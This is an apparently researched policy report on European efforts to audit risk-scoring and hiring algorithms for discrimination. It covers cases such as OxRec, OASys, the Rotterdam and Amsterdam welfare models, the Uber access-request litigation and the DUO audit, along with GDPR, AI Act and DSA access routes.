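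OxRec's developers had trained it on Swedish prisoners released between 2001 and 2009, and the original version included a question about migration background. The Dutch service removed this question to avoid direct discrimination, but applied 30.75% of its weight to everyone, matching the proportion of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. It kept income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, both likely proxies for ethnicity.

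The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted probability by only 0 to 2% on average. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* points out that this reply weakens the case for using the score, because a proxy that adds little accuracy is hard to justify. The reply also doesn't show whether the predictions differ by ethnic group, which the service never measured.

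Trade secrecy cannot explain that omission, since the formula was public. Outsiders lacked the records, but the service could have asked the national statistics office for totals by migration background, as the investigators of the student-grant agency DUO later did. The GDPR also required the service to carry out a data protection impact assessment because OxRec profiles people, but its only assessment of the advisory process did not mention algorithms.

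The Inspectorate regards OxRec as an AI system under the AI Act, though the service disagreed. It does not consider three other tools, which are used for male sex offenders, to be AI because people wrote the tools' rules. If the Inspectorate is right, Article 4a could let the service use ethnicity data to test OxRec for bias, but not the other three tools. The service has since paused OxRec and plans to resume using it after making the improvements.

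#### OASys in England and Wales

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), whose scores can influence sentencing and release. The civil liberties group Statewatch obtained figures showing 9,420 assessments in one week and published them in *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*.

Someone also asked the Ministry of Justice for the guidance it gives to staff who use OASys. The ministry refused, and the British information regulator upheld the refusal in June 2025 on law enforcement grounds (ICO, *Ministry of Justice (MoJ)*, 2025). Privacy was not the issue, because staff guidance need not contain anyone's personal data.

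The ministry itself can compare ethnic groups. A second Statewatch article, *UK: Ministry of Justice secretly developing ‘murder prediction’ system*, reports that the ministry's own research found its models ranked Black offenders by risk less accurately than white offenders. This does not show that the models overestimate Black people's risk, because scores can rank people badly without being too high on average.

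Independent researchers may soon be able to examine the question. In July 2025, the Ministry of Justice added an OASys dataset to its page on the Data First research programme (2020). Accredited researchers can already apply for the programme's linked court and prison records, according to ADR UK's *Ethnic inequalities in the criminal justice system*.

### What journalists obtained on benefit-fraud models

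Benefit agencies use similar scores to choose whom to investigate. A wrongly flagged claimant may face intrusive questions or lose income while officials check the claim. As at DUO, agencies usually know the outcome only for the people they have checked.

**Rotterdam** used a machine-learning model between 2017 and 2021 to rank people on welfare for investigation. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) cites it as a system biased against immigrants. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published the main investigation in 2023. After freedom-of-information requests and long negotiations, the city gave them the code, the list of 315 variables and eventually the model. The city did not intend to release records of real people, but files containing charts also contained the training data, which covered 12,707 past investigations.

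The journalists could therefore vary one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch each raised it. The model had no column for ethnicity, so language was the closest available proxy. The experiment shows that these characteristics affected the score, but not how many innocent people in each group the city investigated. Rotterdam had already stopped using the model when the journalists published their findings.

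**Sweden's** social insurance agency refused to explain the model it used to check claims from parents who stay home with sick children, arguing that disclosure would help people cheat. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* instead obtained data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. The data covered more than 6,000 people investigated in 2017, some chosen by the model and others at random.

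The random group showed how common errors and fraud were among claimants in general. Compared with that group, the model selected too many women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The journalists established this without seeing the model, but their data were seven years old and could not show how the current version behaved.

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores households that together include more than 30 million people. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked for the scoring code. CNAF at first blacked out nearly all the variables, then released two versions it had used between 2010 and 2018. It withheld the current version, arguing that claimants could use it to avoid checks.

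In 2023, La Quadrature ran the old formulas on invented households. Low income, unemployment and living in a poorer area raised the score, as did receiving a disability allowance while working. The tests could not establish how often the formulas wrongly flagged people in each group, because La Quadrature had no records of real claimants. In October 2024, La Quadrature and 14 other organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

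**Amsterdam** was much more open. It designed its Smart Check model to be fair, using 15 variables that excluded nationality and gender. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published an account based on several versions of the model and data on its results, which the city had shared. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data to correct this, but in a trial on real applications the model was biased against Dutch citizens and women instead. The city abandoned it in late 2023. The fairness test on past cases had not predicted how the model would treat new applicants, and the city found this out only because it kept measuring bias during the trial.

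### Which refusals were justified?

The stated reason for withholding the COMPAS formula was trade secrecy. The Swedish and French agencies cited the fear that people would game the system, and the British ministry relied on a closely related exemption for law enforcement. Privacy is the natural reason to withhold the individual records behind the Rotterdam and Amsterdam models, but neither city cited privacy to keep the model itself secret.

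Agencies can reasonably withhold some details to prevent gaming. A claimant who knew that a particular statement about income triggered a check could leave it out. This argument is weaker for age, sex or number of children, which claimants cannot easily change or hide. It does not apply to a table showing how many people in each group the agency selected and how many of them had done nothing wrong, because such a table reveals no variable or weight. The table also does not identify anyone if the groups are large.

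Zaccour and colleagues report that such tables alone served as legal evidence in the Dutch childcare-benefit case. The tax administration had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and had used a risk model to select applications for checks. Under EU equality law, a gap in selection or error rates can shift the burden of proof, even if the claimant cannot explain what caused the gap.

Privacy law also helped to expose and punish the discrimination in this case. The Dutch data protection authority investigated how the tax administration had used applicants' nationality, including as a factor in the risk model. In December 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million for processing the data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way.

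## Is privacy law the real obstacle, or are trade secrets and contracts?

The Dutch data protection authority used privacy law to punish discrimination when it fined the tax administration for the way it had used applicants' nationality. Facebook relied on the same kind of law when it told AlgorithmWatch to stop collecting Instagram posts. People who study audits, or have fought over them, therefore disagree about whether privacy law helps or hinders efforts to expose bias.

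### Three explanations for hidden bias

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius see privacy law itself as an obstacle, because Article 9 of the GDPR can stop even a well-meaning employer from testing its model for ethnic bias.

Critics of the large platforms suspect that companies cite privacy when they mainly want to protect trade secrets and avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Samuel Levine of the US Federal Trade Commission wrote in his letter about the Ad Observatory that he hoped Facebook was not invoking privacy as a pretext.

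Digital rights groups and trade unions see data protection law as a way to find discrimination. *Beyond Simplification* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, describes people's requests for their own data as a central tool for uncovering it. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a report for the German political foundation FES based on ten country studies, calls these requests a "de facto discovery tool" in disputes at work, after the procedure that lets American litigants obtain documents from their opponents. It reports that a platform worker in Italy used data from an access request as evidence in court and became the first in the country to win recognition as an employee.

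One way to distinguish a privacy obstacle from a pretext is to ask whether the company could remove the obstacle itself. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. The owner can disclose it to an auditor. A company can also relax its own terms of service, or agree with its customers to change a contract. But it can't waive its job applicants' rights under Article 9 of the GDPR. Privacy law is therefore a plausible reason for an employer to refuse to release a list of applicants by ethnicity. If the employer won't say how many women and men its model shortlisted, privacy law is very unlikely to be the reason, unless the groups are tiny.

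By this test, trade secrets, legal privilege and fear of gaming explain most of the refusals in the recruitment and risk-score cases. However, counting refusals underestimates the effect of Article 9. An employer that never recorded its applicants' ethnicity has no such data to withhold, and an auditor who knows this may not ask for it.

### What people can demand under the right of access

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask a controller whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy. The controller must also say why it uses the data, who receives it and, if it wasn't collected from that person, where it came from. The controller normally has one month to reply and can't charge for the first copy.

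People don't have to explain why they want their data. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient asked for dental records to bring a claim against the dentist. The EU's Court of Justice held that the dentist had to supply a free copy, even though the patient's purpose had nothing to do with data protection.

Article 15 also requires controllers to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions and about their likely consequences. The duty applies at least to decisions, such as loan refusals, that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It might therefore not cover a model that ranks CVs for a recruiter to read.

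A company cannot always avoid the duty by leaving the final decision to someone else. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that the lender relies on heavily.

### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

Six Uber drivers used Article 15 to find out how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used their ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled for the drivers. Both companies had to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

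The disclosures covered information the drivers could not get from their own apps. Uber had to explain how it used their data to allocate trips and set fares. Ola had to explain its "fraud probability score" and the earnings profiles it kept on drivers, both of which could affect the work they were offered. The companies had argued that their trade secrets justified withholding this information. The court found that withholding it was disproportionate, given how unexplained decisions affected the drivers.

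Four other drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that this review was meaningful for three of the four drivers. Turki reports that nobody had heard the drivers' side, and that Uber had not shown that the reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

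Winning in court did not guarantee an explanation. In October 2023, another Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply properly with the ruling on deactivations.

These cases are good evidence that data protection law can defeat a claim of trade secrecy, but much weaker evidence that it can expose bias. The drivers learned how the platforms had treated them, but not whether the platforms treated drivers of different ethnic origins differently.

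### Why one driver's file cannot show a disparity

In 2017, before the GDPR took effect, Edwards and Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm* that a right to an explanation was unlikely to be a complete remedy for algorithmic harm. They pointed to the exceptions for trade secrets, the right's limit to "solely" automated decisions, and the difficulty of knowing that software had made a decision. They also observed that data protection law gives rights to individuals, whereas algorithms typically do harm by how they classify groups.

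Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information but can't do much with it. Courts have since narrowed some of the gaps they identified. The Amsterdam court did not accept a token human review, and the *SCHUFA* ruling extended the duty to some credit scores. But individual rights are still poorly suited to addressing harm to groups.

Suppose a platform deactivates 2% of the drivers in group A each year and 4% of those in group B. A driver in group B who loses her account can obtain her own records and perhaps an explanation of her fraud score, but she cannot learn from either that her group's rate is twice as high.

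Drivers can start to calculate these rates by pooling their files, but they need a lot of files. With 100 drivers from each group, the expected result is two deactivations in group A and four in group B, a difference that chance could easily produce. A study would need about 1,140 drivers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The drivers who take part may also be unrepresentative, as with job applicants who volunteer their ethnicity.

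Pooling works better for questions about how a platform treats the same people over time. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025) worked with British drivers and union organisers to analyse data that drivers had requested from Uber. The data covered 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell, Uber's share of fares rose and drivers waited longer for work. Pay also became more unequal between drivers.

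Uber did not commission this audit and could not easily have prevented it. Comparing each period with the one before also avoids some of the problems of a self-selected sample, because the same kind of driver appears in both. But 258 drivers would be far too few to detect the difference in deactivations in the example above.

An audit of ethnic bias would also need each driver's ethnicity, which the platform's files are unlikely to contain. Drivers' explicit consent to provide it is more likely to be valid if a union asks than if an employer does, because they have less reason to fear their own union. Article 9 also lets trade unions process such data about their members as part of their legitimate activities, provided they don't disclose it outside the union without consent. A union could perhaps rely on this exception to analyse its members' files itself.

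Collective action could make such projects easier. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to bring complaints and court cases for them, and member states may also let these organisations act without that authorisation. FES recommends making this collective enforcement mandatory across the EU. Edwards and Veale went further and proposed letting regulators and campaign groups review a whole system for accuracy and bias, instead of only challenging decisions on behalf of individuals.

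### Who decides what stays secret

Companies can still withhold part of an explanation, but they no longer make the final decision on how much. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency cited trade secrecy to resist giving her a full explanation.

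The Court of Justice ruled on the dispute, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. The agency could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

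For example, it might explain that she scored 480, that the operator required 500, and that she would have scored 510 at her previous address. This invented explanation would show that her address made the difference without revealing the formula. An auditor would then have a reason to check whether the model uses neighbourhood as a proxy for ethnicity, but the explanation would not prove that the model rejects more people from any group.

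The Court of Justice also held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a general rule, when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

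This procedure answers part of Edwards and Veale's objection about trade secrets. It helps universities and journalists less, because only the person whose data the company used can start it. They need a volunteer whom the model has assessed, and that volunteer will receive information about a single decision.

Freedom-of-information law has no such limit, as the BOSCO case shows. BOSCO is the program the Spanish government uses to check whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a transparency foundation, found that the program was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The government objected mainly on the grounds of intellectual property and the risk that publication would help attackers. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court overturned the lower courts' decisions and ruled that Civio had a right to the code.

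Privacy could hardly have been the main objection, because BOSCO's source code contains rules for assessing applications, not records of applicants. Anyone with the code can read it to find unlawful rules or test it on invented households. Measuring its error rates for each group would still require data on real applicants, and privacy law could again limit access to that data.

### The proposal to limit access requests

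The European Commission wants to let controllers refuse more access requests. It proposed this change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, but the change is not in the AI part of the package, which became law in July 2026.

Article 12(5) currently lets a controller refuse a request, or charge a fee for it, if it is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for example because the person keeps repeating it. The Commission would extend this to requests by people who abuse the right of access for "purposes other than the protection of their data". The controller would need to show only reasonable grounds for believing that a request was excessive.

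A June 2026 draft by the Council of the European Union includes the Commission's explanation, with proposed amendments. The Commission argues that because the right of access favours the people who use it, they should not abuse it. Its examples of abuse are trying to provoke a refusal in order to demand compensation, and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. It wants a lower burden of proof because a controller can't easily prove what another person intended. Turki reports that the Commission presents the package as a way to simplify the law and make European companies more competitive, and estimates that it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That estimate is for the whole package, so we can't tell from it how much the limit on access requests would save.

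In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how the Commission's proposal would have affected four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims, including those against Uber and Ola. According to Turki, they concluded that employers could have resisted access requests by arguing that workers wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might have needed more specific requests, or a lawyer, to obtain data their employer held.

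They also examined a proposed change to the rules on automated decisions. A company can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, and at present it matters whether a person could have made the decision equally well. Under the Commission's text, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision. This would have strengthened Uber's defence of its automated fraud checks, but it should not have released Uber from explaining them, because the duty in Article 15 would still apply.

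The study shows what workers might lose, but not how often. It examined cases that workers or regulators had won, and its results are legal predictions by researchers at a trade union institute. Some lawyers expect a smaller effect. Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification* calls the practical impact speculative and points out that the controller would still have to establish an abuse.

A driver who wants to understand why Uber closed her account could probably still say that she was protecting her own data. Someone who contributes a file to a bias audit has a weaker claim, because the audit's purpose is to compare groups. The Commission also suggested treating "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests as excessive, but an auditor usually wants a person's complete history. The proposal could therefore harm pooled audits more than the individual disputes in the study.

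According to another Mondaq commentary, the proposal's lower burden of proof contrasts with the Court of Justice's decision in *Brillen Rottler*, a recent case about abusive access requests. In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS recommended keeping the present threshold and requiring controllers to demonstrate an abusive intention by the requester. FES wants the legislators to reject the limit entirely. In September, Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* listed the limit among changes that would burden small companies with legal uncertainty, while large ones could afford lawyers to deal with it.

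### Where the governments and Parliament stand

In its June draft, the Council of the European Union moved towards the regulators' position. It replaced the Commission's phrase about "purposes other than the protection of their data" with a test of whether the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention. That would be much safer for auditors, since wanting evidence of discrimination is not in itself abusive.

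Two of the draft's examples of abuse could still cause trouble. One is sending excessive numbers of identical or very similar requests solely to harm the controller. A campaign that collects data from hundreds of drivers will use a standard letter, so a platform might portray the requests as harassment. The other is using the right with the intention of adversely affecting court proceedings. A company might accuse a worker who is gathering evidence of this, although the worker would have a good answer.

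Other parts of the package could make audits easier. The Commission proposed that a controller relying on legitimate interests should be able to cite the benefit to society of detecting and removing bias. It also proposed defining scientific research to include research with a commercial aim. The Council's June draft added that the research must be independent and produce verifiable, transparent results. A university that audits a hiring model and publishes its findings should meet that test, but a consultancy might not if its client can suppress the report.

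The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the Commission's new definition of personal data and proposed rules on pseudonymisation instead. White's summary does not mention access requests, so the June draft is only a guide to the governments' position on them.

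The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position on the proposal. Its industry and civil liberties committees, which share responsibility for it, published a joint draft report in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes that draft as largely preserving the safeguards for people's rights and automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It can then negotiate the final text with the Council. Until a new law applies, controllers have to handle access requests under the existing Article 12(5).

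## Who can be given access when the public cannot?

A bias audit has to compare many people's records, and an access request gives a driver or job applicant only their own. An organisation usually can't publish all the records, but it can let a few people examine them under strict conditions. Europe has four arrangements of this kind.

| Arrangement | Who gets in | What they see | What they may publish | Who can refuse |
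|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act inspection | Regulators | Documents, training data, sometimes source code | Findings, without trade secrets | Hardly anyone, though a company can go to court |
| Digital Services Act research | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted | A platform's internal data | Results, which must be free to read | The regulator; the platform can object |
| Statistical office | The office's own staff | Linked individual records | Totals that identify nobody | The organisation under audit, or the office |
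| Supervised test environment | The developer and its regulator | Whatever the project requires | A report on the lessons | The regulator or the developer |

### What regulators can inspect

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products against EU rules and now enforce most of the AI Act. Under Article 74, the provider of a high-risk system must give them full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. An authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and if tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient.

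A provider can't refuse the authority access on the grounds of trade secrecy, but Article 78 requires the authority to protect trade secrets, ask only for data it strictly needs, and delete that data when it no longer needs it. The public may therefore learn that a hiring model broke the law but not how the model works.

These powers are better suited to examining a model than to measuring its effects. The authority can also ask an employer for records of the model's decisions on real applicants, but it can't obtain ethnicity data that nobody collected. A provider that did collect ethnicity data under Article 4a may already have deleted them, as that article requires.

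Equality bodies, such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, have a separate right of access under Article 77. Under the original AI Act, they could request documents directly but had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they send their requests to the authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. The amendments also extend the right from "documentation" to "any information or documentation" and require a machine-readable format. If the documents are not enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can still ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

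The new route should help an equality body that doesn't know which company holds a document, but it makes the body dependent on another regulator's staff. This dependence is a real risk in Germany, where the Federal Network Agency supervises both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reports that the government plans no additional posts for the agency's work on services and platforms, although the agency has far fewer staff than it is calculated to need.

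The amendments also put the European Commission's AI Office in sole charge of some systems, including those built into the largest online platforms. It can enter business premises, copy records, and order a company to explain its system and keep data it might otherwise delete. It may appoint independent experts and auditors to help, so a university researcher could see a platform's model. But the AI Office would choose the researcher and could use the information only to enforce the AI Act.

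There will be little to enforce with most of these powers for some time. The duties for systems used in recruitment, credit and welfare start on 2 December 2027, and they don't apply to systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could keep using an old CV-screening model indefinitely without meeting these duties. Until the duties apply, data protection authorities can use their existing GDPR powers, as the Dutch authority did in the childcare-benefit case.

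The AI Act also creates an EU register of high-risk systems. Anyone will be able to look up a hiring or welfare system and read its purpose, but not its error rates. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control are listed in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. A reoffending prediction tool used by a law enforcement body would probably be listed there, so a journalist might not learn that it exists.

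Some providers will claim that a system on the high-risk list is exempt because it poses no significant risk. They must still register the system and name the exemption they rely on. But after the amendments, their entries no longer include a short summary of the reasons or the countries where the system is available. An outside auditor who doubts the exemption will have less information for checking it.

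### How vetted researchers apply for platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a way to get access to a company's internal data, which the AI Act does not. It applies only to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large because at least 10% of the EU population use them each month. Researchers must be studying a "systemic risk", which includes harm to fundamental rights, so bias in the delivery of job adverts should qualify.

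The procedure has been in place since October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules, known as a delegated act, took effect. It has six steps:

1. The researcher consults the platform's data catalogue, which describes data it holds and suggests how to provide access. These suggestions do not bind the regulator, according to the European Union's delegated act.
2. The researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. They can apply in their own country, but the coordinator where the platform is established makes the decision, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains. For most of the largest platforms, including those of Meta, Google and TikTok, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
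3. The coordinator checks whether the researcher belongs to a research institution, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and needs the data for the study. It has 80 working days to do this and to formulate a "reasoned request" to the platform, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*.
4. The platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger its security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative. This stage can take up to 30 days.
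5. If they still disagree, the parties can try mediation. A platform that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing at all may have to appeal in Ireland as soon as it receives the request, the law firm Matheson warns in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.
6. The researcher gets access through a programming interface or a secure processing environment, where they can analyse the data under supervision. They must publish the results free of charge, without revealing personal data.

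Even a smooth application could therefore take about 20 weeks, and researchers who want to compare two platforms have to apply separately for each. Applicants must also prepare a data management plan and a data protection impact assessment, and meet recognised information security standards. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, lists these requirements in notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

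### The first applications

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for data from social media platforms. The applications covered subjects including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Weller said that coordinators had still not approved any applications.

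One team has described its rejection in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). It applied for TikTok data and heard from Coimisiún na Meán on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The application failed on five of seven points. The regulator found that the team had not:

- proved that it met the conditions for vetted researchers
- said enough about its independence from commercial interests
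- shown that it could keep the data secure and confidential
- justified the data and the periods it asked for
- explained what it would publish, given the data protection concerns.

Three of these points concern privacy or are closely related to it, since asking for too much data conflicts with data minimisation. But a regulator, not TikTok or the GDPR, stopped the project. It judged the application incomplete, and a better one might succeed. The team's experience can't show how often this happens, but there were no approvals at all for almost 11 months, which suggests that the difficulties were common.

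Article 40(12) gives researchers a second route, for data already publicly accessible on a platform. They apply to the platform itself, which gives the company more influence. According to Bruns, X rejected about three quarters of the applications recorded in a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Researchers report their own results to the tracker, so these shares may not be representative, but a difference this large is hard to explain by the quality of the applications alone.

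The Commission's December 2025 decision against X covered this route as well as X's advert archive. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that platforms may not use prices to restrict research, or reject researchers merely because they work outside the EU or don't belong to an institution. The law does not exclude researchers outside the EU, though X had claimed that data protection required it to reject them. The decision also establishes that platforms cannot use their contracts to ban qualifying researchers from scraping (automatically copying) web pages (Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*).

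This would have strengthened AlgorithmWatch's position in its dispute over Instagram, where Facebook relied on a similar ban. It would not have resolved the whole dispute, because personalised feeds contain posts that are not public, and platforms still disagree about which data count as public.

### Why most decision models fall outside the Digital Services Act

An employer that screens CVs, a bank that scores borrowers and a welfare agency that selects claimants for checks are not online platforms under the DSA, and they have far fewer than the 45 million monthly users that designation requires. Researchers therefore can't use Article 40 to see their models or records, even if a biased decision could do serious harm.

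There are some exceptions. LinkedIn is on the list, so a researcher could ask for data on which users see a job advert. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) in August 2026. But if an employer uses an OpenAI language model in its recruitment software, ChatGPT's designation probably does not give researchers access to the employer's records.

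Vetted researchers also can't get data from a platform that doesn't have it. If LinkedIn does not record its European users' ethnicity, a vetted researcher still has to find that data elsewhere and meet the conditions for an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

### How a statistical office filled the missing column

Auditors of DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, obtained the missing data on students' migration background from a statistical office. Lawyers had noticed that nearly all the students they defended against fraud accusations had a migration background. But their clients were not a random sample, and DUO did not know the background of the students it had scored.

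Statistics Netherlands has population records showing where residents and their parents were born. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, held the risk scores and knew which students it had selected for checks. Statistics Netherlands could link the two sets of records, count the students in each group and return only the totals. Neither DUO nor its auditor, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, had to learn any student's background.

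The auditors need to decide which totals to request before the office does the counting. These invented figures show why:

| Type of education | Dutch origin: selected / total | Non-European background: selected / total |
|---|---|---|
| Vocational | 1,600 / 20,000 (8%) | 900 / 10,000 (9%) |
| Higher | 400 / 80,000 (0.5%) | 100 / 10,000 (1%) |
| All | 2,000 / 100,000 (2%) | 1,000 / 20,000 (5%) |

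The bottom row is enough to reveal a gap of 3 percentage points. The other rows help to explain it. Half of the students with a non-European background are in vocational education, compared with a fifth of those of Dutch origin. If both groups had the same selection rates within each type of education as students of Dutch origin, the rate for students with a non-European background would be:

(0.5 × 8%) + (0.5 × 0.5%) = 4.25%

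So 2.25 of the 3 points come from the model's use of education, and the other 0.75 from differences within each type. The agency still has to justify using education, which is working as a proxy here.

In the real audit, the totals confirmed that students with a non-European migration background had been more likely to receive a high risk score and to be checked. The totals also showed that this disparity was linked to two of the score's variables, the type of education and the distance from the parents' home.

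The first investigation led the Dutch government to apologise in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In November 2024, once the national figures were available, education minister Eppo Bruins set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students for fines and for grants they had been made to return.

For public bodies, this may be the best of the four arrangements, because it measures ethnic disparities without creating a new register of people's ethnicity. But the organisation under audit still has to agree to hand over its records. The auditors also have to trust the office's linking and counting, and can't rerun the analysis with a different definition.

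"Migration background" is an imperfect substitute for ethnicity, too. Statistics Netherlands derived it from the birthplace of a person and their parents, so someone whose grandparents came from Suriname counted as Dutch. An audit could miss discrimination against that person.

An employer would find the method harder to copy. DUO had records on hundreds of thousands of students, with identifiers that allowed reliable linking. If an employer had 200 minority applicants, the totals would be so small once split by education and decision that the office might round or withhold them to protect privacy. Pooling records from many employers would make the totals larger, but would hide which employers discriminated.

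### Testing under a regulator's supervision

In a regulatory sandbox, a developer works on a system with guidance from its regulator. Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR, and its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has run a sandbox since 2021. NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, was one of the first participants.

NAV wanted a model to predict how long people on sick leave would remain off work. It normally has to hold a meeting with the employee and employer within 26 weeks, unless this is clearly unnecessary, and it suspected that many of these meetings achieved little. The predictions would help its advisers decide whom to invite. A wrong prediction could deprive someone of support or waste everyone's time.

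Datatilsynet's report of January 2022 distinguished between using the model and developing it. NAV probably had a legal basis to use a prediction to support an adviser's decision, because the law already required it to assess whether a meeting was needed. NAV's legal basis for training the model was much less certain. Training required the records, including health data, of large numbers of people who had already returned to work and would gain nothing from the prediction. NAV's legislation allowed it to use such data to handle cases, but did not clearly allow it to use the data to build machine-learning models.

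The same distinction matters to a bias auditor, because testing past predictions also reuses records of people whose cases have closed. A public body may have the data it needs and a regulator willing to help, but still lack a law that clearly allows it to use the data this way. The sandbox could only identify this gap, because Datatilsynet gives guidance and does not grant exemptions from the GDPR.

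The AI Act is somewhat more permissive. Article 59 lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data, under strict conditions, to build certain systems in the public interest, including some for public services. Every member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a deadline the 2026 amendments postponed by a year. The amendments also require data protection authorities to take part when a project uses personal data.

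A sandbox is still a poor substitute for an outside audit. Developers join voluntarily, usually before their systems have affected anyone, and researchers and journalists have no right to take part. Under the AI Act, the final report becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree. Norway's published report on NAV helped other agencies by explaining the legal problem, but it did not measure whether the model treated groups differently.

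### Should civil society have a right to audit?

None of these arrangements lets a campaign group or journalist examine a hiring model against the employer's wishes. Hartmann and colleagues call this a regulatory gap. They propose that the AI Act give researchers and civil society access to high-risk systems, and that the DSA treat journalists and non-governmental organisations as potential vetted researchers.

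One proposal sets black-box access as the minimum, preferably without requiring formal accreditation. It also includes a right to scrape and legal protection for auditors acting in good faith. Vetted researchers would get more access, in tiers that rise with the sensitivity of the information.

Advocates of giving outsiders access mainly argue that official auditors miss problems. Wirecard, a German payments company, passed several audits before journalists exposed its fraud. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face recognition systems, but had not measured differences between demographic groups before *Gender Shades* found them using only commercially available access. Some of the companies studied then improved their systems' performance on Black women. These examples show that outsiders can find what official auditors miss, but not how often, because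 unsuccessful investigations attract less attention.

Hartmann and colleagues also answer several objections, with varying success.

Companies fear that auditors will reveal trade secrets. The proposed solution is a nondisclosure agreement, combined with protection for auditors who leak something by accident. This can work if the agreement covers the model's weights and code. If it also covers the audit results, the company can again suppress a damaging finding, so the law would have to guarantee the right to publish selection and error rates.

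The reply on privacy is weaker. The paper points to techniques for anonymising data while still giving access, but Zaccour and colleagues found in simulations that some ways of protecting data, especially synthetic records, can hide the gap an auditor is looking for. A secure environment, where researchers analyse real records and can take away only checked totals, would work better, though it costs more to run.

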